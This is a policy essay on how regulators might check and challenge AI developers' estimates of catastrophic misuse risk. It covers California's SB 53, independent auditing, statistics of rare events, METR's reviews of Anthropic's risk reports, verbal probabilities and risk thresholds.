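California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the situation, so sincere belief in an absurdly low number shouldn't be enough to protect a developer.

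The clause should work best against specific claims. If a developer wrote that its classifiers were running for every user while its engineers knew they were not, the attorney general could prove the statement false. Proving that "very low" is false would be much harder, particularly if the developer reached it by lowering five inputs slightly, with an expert supporting each change. Anthropic's February 2026 rating would probably have counted as a good-faith statement, but a court might still have asked whether it was reasonable not to check the contractors' platforms.

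The ban could therefore encourage developers to be vague, since a percentage is easier to dispute than a verbal description. The same section requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and the results, so they can't avoid the subject completely. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public version.

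The maximum penalty under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, and only the attorney general can sue. Even if he caught every false statement, the penalty for one would be a thousandth of the gain from the hypothetical release. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Bad publicity would probably cost a developer more than the fine.

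Outsiders have already tried to use SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without following its own safety framework, which the law makes binding. The accusation was about promised safeguards, which are easier to check than a probability.

### Protecting people who know the real number

Some NASA engineers put the chance of a shuttle disaster at 1 in 100, while some managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If an AI company has a similar disagreement, its employees may be the only people who can tell the regulator.

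SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation. They can sue, but can obtain only injunctions and their lawyers' fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). An engineer who lost a well-paid job could win the case and still be much worse off. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The Assembly's analysis shows that contractors lost their protection.

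That omission could matter a great deal, because the contractors on the platforms with Anthropic's biological classifiers off were well placed to notice if the model answered questions it should have refused.

Anthropic's policy goes further than the law in some respects. Williams and Freund report that its staff can flag possible violations anonymously, and that the company shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have ordinary clearance. This gives more people a chance to notice a bad input. It would help less with a culture like NASA's, where managers and engineers could discuss the same evidence and still give estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. An anonymous survey of the staff who test the models, with the results sent straight to the regulator, would at least reveal a gap of that size.

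### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The best experimental evidence about correcting biased reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution each year. The auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and some could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

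Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For half of the plants, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
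- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

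Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, and their result comes from one industry in one state. An auditor with a measuring device also has a much easier job than somebody estimating the chance of an epidemic. The second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place a couple of weeks later, but nobody can check a misuse probability by measuring it again.

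A second team could still repeat a developer's red-team tests, check that its safeguards were running and ask a new panel of experts about the most important inputs. A fee on developers could pay for this without letting any of them choose the team. The regulator would also have to watch for overestimates, which evaluators may report if they expect blame only for missed dangers.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for broad external review of its Risk Reports. They reply that the company could help create them by promising to use them. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence. Gujarat also had formal rules to protect its auditors' independence, but more than a quarter of their reports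 were false.

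## How can an estimate of a rare event be checked?

It could take centuries to check an estimate for something as rare as a deliberately caused epidemic by waiting to see whether one happens.

### What quiet years prove

In GovAI's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% without dangerous AI help and 1.0% with it. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% (0.9985^10) if the lower figure is right and 90.4% (0.99^10) if the higher one is. After ten such years, a regulator who initially thought the two figures equally likely should give the lower one a 52% chance.

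By convention, statisticians reject a hypothesis if it would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one less than 5% of the time. The table shows how many years without an event it takes to reject an estimate by this standard.

| Yearly probability | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 29 |
| 1.0% | 90.4% | 299 |
| 0.15% | 98.5% | about 2,000 |
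| 0.01% | 99.9% | about 30,000 |

(The rule of three gives almost the same answers for the rarer events.) These figures also assume the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

Years without an epidemic can only count against estimates that are too high, but a regulator usually worries that a developer's estimate is too low. If a developer files an annual probability of 0.01% when the true figure is 1%, there is a 90.4% chance that no epidemic will occur in the next ten years and the filing will look right. An epidemic would be strong evidence against the filing, but it would come too late to be useful, and investigators might not be able to establish whether the attacker had used AI.

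Combining several developers' records helps much less than combining several banks' records. Each bank has its own losses, but ten developers who forecast whether the world will have an epidemic next year are all forecasting the same event. Together they get only one result a year, so rejecting an estimate of 1.0% still takes 299 years.

Each developer could instead forecast epidemics caused with its own model. Ten developers would then produce ten results a year, but if the total risk is 1.0%, each developer's share is about 0.1%. Rejecting an estimate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 developer-years without such an epidemic, or 300 years with ten developers.

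Combining records works better for local harms. If the yearly chance of a hospital shutdown were 10% in each of 29 countries, and the countries were independent, the chance of a year with no shutdown in any of them would be only 4.7%. But criminal gangs work across borders, so a year without a shutdown in one country makes the same more likely in the others.

### Forecasting the steps before a catastrophe

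Regulators can learn more by looking at events that have to happen before a catastrophe. Suppose two analysts agree that 2% of attempts to start an epidemic succeed, but one puts the yearly risk at 1.0% and the other at 0.15%. (These attempt figures are invented.) The first analyst must expect an attempt about every two years, and the second about every thirteen. If attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of ten years without one is 0.7% for the first analyst and 47% for the second. Even if the police notice only half of all attempts, the chance of ten years without a known attempt is 8% for the first and 69% for the second. Ten years without a known attempt would therefore be good evidence against the first analyst's estimate, while ten years without an epidemic would barely count against either.

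Forecasts of more common events can be checked even sooner. A developer could forecast whether a jailbreak will become public by June, whether its next model will pass a particular hacking test, or whether an outside team will get past its classifiers within a week. Suppose it gives 40 independent events a 10% chance each. If those estimates are right, about four of the events should happen, and the chance of ten or more happening is only about 0.5%.

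A regulator could set a lower threshold and question any developer if eight or more of its 40 events happen. It would question an accurate developer about 4% of the time. If a developer's "10%" events really happened 25% of the time, the regulator would question it 82% of the time, and so would have a good chance of detecting a serious bias within a year.

These figures depend heavily on the 40 events being independent. If the events instead come in eight groups of five, and all the events in a group happen together or not at all, an accurate developer has a 19% chance of seeing ten or more. Events could easily be linked in this way if one new jailbreak defeated five safeguards at once. The questions should therefore cover different parts of the risk, and the regulator should choose them, because a developer could fill the list with events it knows how to predict.

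A good record on such questions would support a risk model's inputs much more than its overall estimate, because a developer could predict every jailbreak correctly and still be wrong about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

### Recording predictions before the test

A forecast is only useful as a check if the developer can't change it afterwards. Anthropic already does something close to this for its safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties it ran between April and September.

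The date and the preserved wording are useful, but the confidence level, "moderate", is too vague to score. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25 if "moderate" meant 50% and 0.04 if it meant 80%. Anthropic also chose the goal, worked towards it and judged the result, so its success partly reflects effort rather than foresight.

Developers could record predictions about their uplift trials in the same way. Before a trial starts, the developer would tell the regulator how many people will take part, which score counts as dangerous and what result it expects. If it ran three trials and reported only the most reassuring one, the regulator would know to ask for the other two results. A surprising result, even one below the danger threshold, would also show that the developer understands its model less well than it thought.

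### Using near misses

The European code treats near misses as evidence too. According to Samwald and colleagues, a developer must reassess its safety framework if a near miss involving its own model or a similar one suggests that any of its models poses an unacceptable risk. The code also warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before anybody realises it matters, so developers need to keep records beforehand. During Anthropic's classifier gap, for example, logging was off too.

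A regulator could score such a gap much as nuclear analysts score failures at power plants. Suppose analysts put the chance that one of the 50,000 contractors would try to build a weapon at 1 in 100, the chance that the model's help would be decisive at 1 in 20, and the chance that nobody would stop the attack at 1 in 10. (All three are invented.) The gap would score

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000, or 0.005%.

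Over many years, the scores should add up to roughly the risk the developer filed. If it had filed 0.001% a year for all routes to a catastrophe, this incident would account for five years' worth of risk. One such incident could be bad luck, but a second in the following year would be hard to reconcile with the filing.

Companies can't learn from near misses they don't hear about. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how officials sort those reports as one of the law's important design choices. Sorting matters because the most informative reports may look minor. For example, nobody was hurt in the classifier gap.

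### A second team

Another team can check a risk model by repeating the work in one of two ways. It can run the same model on the same inputs, which catches calculation mistakes. This would have exposed the faulty formula for repeated attacks in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. Or it can start again from the raw evidence and choose its own scenarios and experts, which tests the judgements as well.

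The second kind is more expensive, but it is much more informative if the team doesn't see the first answer. If two teams working separately get 0.2% and 0.3%, they may still share a mistake, but the result doesn't depend much on who did the work. If they get 0.2% and 5%, the regulator learns that each team's range of uncertainty should be at least as wide as the gap between the two estimates.

Repeating a test also requires a clear description of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

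### Which disagreement matters?

Reviewers can dispute dozens of inputs, but most of the disputes will not affect the decision. To find the ones that will, the analyst uses sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time across its plausible range and checking whether the result crosses the regulator's limit.

In the hospital example, the yearly chance of a shutdown with AI was 30%. Suppose the regulator's limit is 20%. The ranges below are invented.

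| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Yearly chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 6 | 4–9 | 21–42% |
| Attempts per group | 24 | 18–30 | 24–36% |
| Breaking in | 12.5% | 6–15% | 16–35% |
| Reaching the main systems | 20% | 15–30% | 24–42% |
| Locking enough of them | 10% | 8–14% | 25–40% |

Only a lower chance of breaking in can bring the result below 20%. The risk is too high whether there are four groups or nine, so the regulator should spend its money on a better test of how often criminals can break in.

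But changing one input at a time can miss combinations. With four groups and 18 attempts each, the chance falls to 16.5%, though neither change is enough alone. A developer that wanted a low number would look for such combinations, so reviewers should also test several favourable inputs together.

METR did an analysis of this kind when it measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether the estimate reached the threshold therefore depended on choices about which people could reasonably disagree, and a reader who saw only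 "1.9" would not have known that.

### METR's review of the February report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed public examples of outsiders checking a developer's risk rating. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report covered the "very low" risk rating for automated research, not misuse. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in those fields.

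Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

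Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the employees who had given the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR could learn this only because Anthropic told it in private correspondence.

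METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its rating, but agreed with the rating anyway, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It would be useful for regulators to judge the estimate and the argument for it separately too, because a developer who reaches a correct estimate with a bad argument has been lucky and may get the next model's estimate wrong.

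Anthropic responded to the criticism. METR sent it a list of disagreements in March and two versions of the review in April. The second version left out the objection about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. METR's main complaint, about the 50% option, was in both versions.

### What the private version revealed

The review of Anthropic's August report shows how much reviewers can gain from seeing unpublished material. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private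 figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public report could have thought the company was more confident than it was.

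METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report and nearly four months after the end of the period it covered. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. The timing alone doesn't show that the review was the reason.

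### Who gets access

METR's position improved a good deal during 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review, although it made no redactions. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which drew only on the company's internal version of the August report, and again it redacted nothing.

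In October Anthropic announced new terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own staff and can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, as an evaluator. SecureBio has the biological expertise to dispute a misuse estimate, so it could help fill the gap METR left in February.

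But Anthropic's own policy doesn't require anyone to check that estimate. Under the current version, Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model that could help an amateur start a pandemic would not trigger a review unless it had also crossed the research threshold. Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so a private estimate just below two could make a review voluntary instead of compulsory. To its credit, Anthropic had METR review the August report anyway.

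The one other route is an external review requested by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Thezvi reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time. If it did, under the policy, each section would go to at least one reviewer, including the sections on weapons.

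The European code generally requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model for systemic risks before release, unless a signatory can't find suitable evaluators or its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. After release, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The second version lets evaluators find out what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

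But an evaluator who can ask Claude ten thousand questions still won't know the reasoning behind an estimate, such as how many attackers the developer assumed. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research had the opposite limitation. According to Brinsa, METR saw internal records and interviewed researchers, but didn't ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. To check a misuse probability properly, a reviewer would need access to both the model and the developer's reasoning.

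### Secrecy about weapons

A full public account of a biological risk estimate could help an attacker, because it would have to explain which steps are hardest and which safeguards are weakest. This is a good reason for secrecy, but developers have other reasons too. Anthropic's October announcement mentions both information that malicious actors could use and commercially sensitive information.

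The second kind has caused most of the trouble so far. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) and refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

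A regulator could reasonably let a developer hide a laboratory technique from the public indefinitely, but require it to show commercial secrets to officials who are legally bound to protect them. Under the European code, the AI Office already receives companies' unredacted safety frameworks.

Many of the inputs to a misuse estimate are safe to publish. For example, Anthropic published its three ranges for novel weapons, and outsiders could dispute them without learning how to make such weapons. The dangerous inputs are mostly details about particular agents and methods, and about safeguards that an attacker could still exploit.

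The public has to rely on reviewers who can see those details. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so showing one to ten vetted outsiders would add fairly little to the risk of a leak. Under its policy, the company also asks external reviewers to say whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with it, so the public can learn that a hidden fact matters without learning what it is.

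The public still has to trust the reviewers. A regulator could reduce the trust required by giving the same unredacted file to two vetted teams that don't communicate, and publishing both teams' estimates next to the developer's. If the developer filed 0.01% and the teams estimated 0.3% and 0.5%, the public could tell that the filing needed an explanation without seeing the biology.

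## What should a filed estimate contain, and what decisions can rest on it?

People can't dispute a developer's estimate until they know what it means, and they interpret phrases like "very unlikely" in widely different ways. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the range US intelligence agencies assign to the phrase, which is 5–20% for "very unlikely". An answer of 1–15% would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19.

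People who saw only the probability words scored 32% on average. The score rose to 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets after the phrase, but only to 39% when people could click through to a table of definitions, because fewer than half opened it. A developer should therefore print its numbers beside the word every time, not in an appendix.

The answers varied more for "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of 21 percentage points) than for "very likely" (13 points). Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice at judging unlikely events because they pay less attention to things that don't happen. Developers use phrases like "very unlikely" when they rate the risk of a catastrophe.

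Official definitions also vary. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% at NATO and 66–100% at the UN's climate panel. Such scales are too coarse for catastrophic risks. The American scale has a single phrase, "almost no chance", for anything below 5%, so GovAI's two estimates of the yearly risk of an epidemic, 0.15% and 1.0%, would get the same phrase. The word "rare" doesn't solve this, because people in the health studies pooled in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* took it to mean a risk of about 10%.

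Language models could add to the confusion if developers use them to draft filings or officials use them to summarise filings. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability they assigned to eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but took "possible" to mean about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human definitions to convert models' expressions of doubt into numbers. In seven of eight tests, the numbers were of some use in identifying wrong answers, but for GPT-4o on one set of maths problems they did worse than chance.

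### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine a word for probability with a word for severity in a table called a risk matrix, and the European code allows a similar pair of words. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and can rank the smaller risk above the larger one.

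For example, suppose a risk matrix rates probabilities below 1% as "low" and those from 1% to 10% as "medium", and rates damage between $10 million and $1 billion as "medium". A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million is low in probability and medium in damage. A 1.1% chance of losing $11 million is medium in both, so it ranks higher. But the first risk has an expected harm of $8.1 million and the second only about $120,000.

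Cox found that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. AI-assisted scams happen every day and nobody has yet used a chatbot to cause an epidemic, so AI misuse fits this pattern.

### Numbers that look too certain

Numbers, however, can make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor call this laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about human extinction, but a filing that gave the yearly chance of an epidemic as 0.137% could have the same problem.

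Experimental evidence suggests that numbers help the people who read estimates more than the people who make them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But using numbers in their own estimates made the professionals more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. A regulator could therefore benefit from a number even if producing it made the developer's staff too confident.

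Training might help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. Developers could also state probabilities in coarse bands. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by other researchers in which each band covers roughly a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year.

### A filing for the hospital example

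A good filing for the hospital example might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Criminals use the model to break in or to write malware, and the attack closes a hospital in the country for more than 24 hours. Translating a ransom note doesn't count. |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Attackers | Criminal groups seeking a ransom (separate filings cover states and lone amateurs) |
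| Safeguards assumed | Malware classifiers running for every outside user, including contractors |
| Baseline | 18% chance of a closure without AI, 26% with rivals' models, 30% with this model as well |
| Estimate | 10%, with a range of 3–30% |
| Dissent | One of five panellists put success per attempt at 0.6%, which would make the estimate 23% |
| What would change it | Two closures by June, a jailbreak that stays public for a week, or a platform without classifiers |
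| Revisions | 4 November 2026: raised from 7% to 10% after police identified two more groups |

The filing also lists the inputs and their sources.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 6 | 4–9 | Police |
| Attempts per group | 24 | 18–30 | Hospitals' incident reports |
| Share of attempts using the model | 30% | 15–60% | Company accounts matched with 50 attacks that police investigated |
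| Success per attempt | 0.25% | 0.1–0.6% | Panel of five specialists |

Six groups making 24 attempts each would make 144 in total, about 43 of them with this model. The chance that at least one of the 43 succeeds is 1 − 0.9975^43, or about 10%. The range of 3–30% assumes that errors in the four inputs are independent. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the estimate could be anywhere from 1% to 62%, and the filing should include that wider range too.

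Suppose a hospital researcher disputes the third input. The 30% comes from the company finding its own users behind 15 of the 50 attacks. But in an earlier test, the same matching method found only half of the red-teamers who posed as criminals. If it also misses half of real criminals, then criminals used the model in 30 of the 50 attacks, so the share is 60% and the estimate rises from 10% to 19%.

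The company might reply that red-teamers hide better than most criminals and propose 45%, which would make the estimate 15%. Whichever figure the regulator accepts, the revision log should record the old and new values, the objection and the reply.

The challenge would not change the 30% total risk to hospitals, because it concerns which model the criminals used, not how many attacks there were. But a 60% share would raise the marginal risk from four percentage points to about eight, if the same proportion of the criminals who used the model would have failed without it.

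Other objections would change the estimate less. If each group made 30 attempts instead of 24, the estimate would rise only to 13%. The regulator would therefore learn more by testing the matching method again than by counting attempts more carefully.

A filing about an epidemic could use the same lines, with the number of attempts marked as an assumption.

### Ranking risks and choosing safeguards

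The filing is accurate enough for some decisions. If a developer puts expected harm at $3 million a year from hospital attacks and $300 million from scams, it should work on scams first, even if both figures are wrong by a factor of five.

Choosing a safeguard requires more accuracy. At $29 million per successful attack, the filing's range implies expected harm of about $0.9 million to $10.5 million a year. A safeguard that halved criminals' use of the model would prevent $0.45 million to $5.2 million of that damage, if they didn't switch to a rival's model. It would be worth buying for $400,000 but not for $6 million. At $2 million, the decision would depend on where in the range the true figure lay.

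### Why estimates should not yet decide releases

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would exceed that limit. Companies would base their decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Risk estimates would help set the capability threshold but would not by themselves determine whether a model could be released.

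Their main reason is that capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. They also worry that a limit on the estimate would encourage low estimates, so they suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack. That makes it harder for one optimistic assessor to lower the whole estimate, although the developer might still choose the assessors.

GovAI's epidemic model shows how the method could work. In the model, the annual risk rises by 0.85 percentage points if AI adds ten points to the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus. Assuming the extra risk is proportional to the increase in that share, a regulator who would accept only 0.17 points of extra risk would set the capability threshold at a two-point increase.

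The threshold depends on the risk estimate, so an error in the estimate causes an error in the threshold. If GovAI's figure were five times too high, the right threshold would be ten points instead of two. A two-point threshold would also be hard to test, because a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, compared with about 140 for a rise from 5% to 15%.

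Even so, the recommendation seems right for catastrophes. The regulator can publicly debate and set the threshold before anyone knows which company's model will reach it first. When a developer later wants to release a model, the debate can be about a test result instead of how many terrorists there are.

Koessler and colleagues would still allow a high risk estimate to be grounds for requiring the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests, and the regulator might have a veto. They also expect to rely more on estimates as the methods improve. There has been progress since 2024, but in December 2025 SaferAI still advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers from its cyber models.

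Touzet and colleagues outline a stronger role for estimates. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a predefined limit before certifying a release. Unlike a capability test, this would give the public a direct say in how much risk it accepts.

But somebody has to choose the limit, and acceptable limits vary widely between established industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British commission considered a yearly probability of one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss agency considered one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

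A limit on the estimate itself could work for hospital attacks, because a few years of records would show whether a developer's estimates were consistently too low. For an epidemic, the regulator might have to wait centuries for that evidence.

### An attempt at common thresholds

In July 2026, researchers working with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, tried to turn companies' different thresholds into common minimum ones. For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed all 32 steps within a fixed limit on computation.

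No model had done this before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI added safeguards under its own cyber threshold, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A shared threshold would have applied to both companies.

A single success is enough to cross the proposed rule's threshold, even though the rule is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval the researchers chose, one success meets that requirement, however many other attempts fail. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-attempt tests. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 would not have crossed.

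The researchers also estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage. They call their inputs illustrative, and they chose the baseline figures for ten kinds of attack to total $500 billion. The estimate would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes such as phishing. The estimate therefore gives little reason to set the threshold at this test. The researchers instead justify the threshold by the change from no completed attacks to some.

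Another warning sign is that two methods gave very different figures for the chance of taking over a company's network. The simulated attack gave 60%, while multiplying the chances of the separate stages gave 8.4%. The total uses the higher figure.

The conclusion that public access would add far more than the researchers' reference point of $1 billion is rougher but holds up better. Even if the baseline were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, public access would add $13.6 billion a year. The researchers took the $1 billion figure from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, so crossing it doesn't mean that a model poses a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders.

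For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not propose a working threshold. The researchers wanted a test that covers every stage of an attack, that several companies have validated, and on which models still have room to improve, but found none. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, but the researchers think the physical stages are the main obstacle. They found no suitable estimates of how much AI helps with those stages. There are also too few past attacks to check any estimate against.

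### Margins, default values and floors

A regulator could correct developers' estimates by a fixed rule. The simplest such rule is a safety margin based on past errors, which can be applied without finding out which inputs were wrong. But a developer that knows the regulator will multiply its next estimate by three can file a third of what it believes. Comparing the top of the developer's range with the limit has a similar weakness, because it rewards the developer for publishing a narrow range.

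Mandatory default values would stop developers from choosing some inputs themselves. The number of attackers is a good candidate because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. If every developer used the government's figure, officials could also compare filings more easily. But a bad default would make every filing wrong in the same direction.

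Developers should be able to replace a default if they have better evidence, but they will mostly do so when the evidence helps them. Suppose criminals use half of all models in 5% of their attempts and the other half in 15%, and the default is 10%. Developers in the first group will prove that their share is 5%, while those in the second will accept the default. The average filing will then be 7.5% instead of the true 10%. A default of 15% would correct the average and give developers a reason to collect evidence.

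A floor sets the lowest estimate a developer may use, much as the output floor limits how far banks can reduce their required capital. It is most useful for very small probabilities. If no test can distinguish a yearly risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, a floor of 0.1% prevents a developer from gaining anything by claiming the lower number. But it also removes the reward for reducing the risk below 0.1%. A developer that spent $50 million to reach 0.01% would have to file the same number as one that had stopped at 0.1%. The regulator could make an exception when independent reviewers confirm the improvement.

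### Safety cases and capability rules

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are useful because reviewers can challenge each claim without needing a probability for the whole argument. A developer might show, for example, that a weak model couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer starts from the conclusion it wants to defend. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not aim to find every route to harm or to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. A long argument can also be less certain than it looks. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models as evidence within safety cases, which would at least make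 it harder to ignore a dangerous scenario.

Capability rules require particular safeguards once a model passes a test. They are attractive because nobody has to guess how many people want to start an epidemic, and an outside team can repeat the test. But the same model poses very different risks depending on who can use it and what safeguards it has. A strict rule could block a model that only a few vetted laboratories would use, and millions of people could be allowed to use a model that falls just below a lax threshold.

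Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. Fixed guarantees are harder to give for AI, because developers can't show from a model's design that it will never answer a dangerous question. A regulator could still require working classifiers on every platform that outsiders can reach, and an auditor could check this without estimating any probability.
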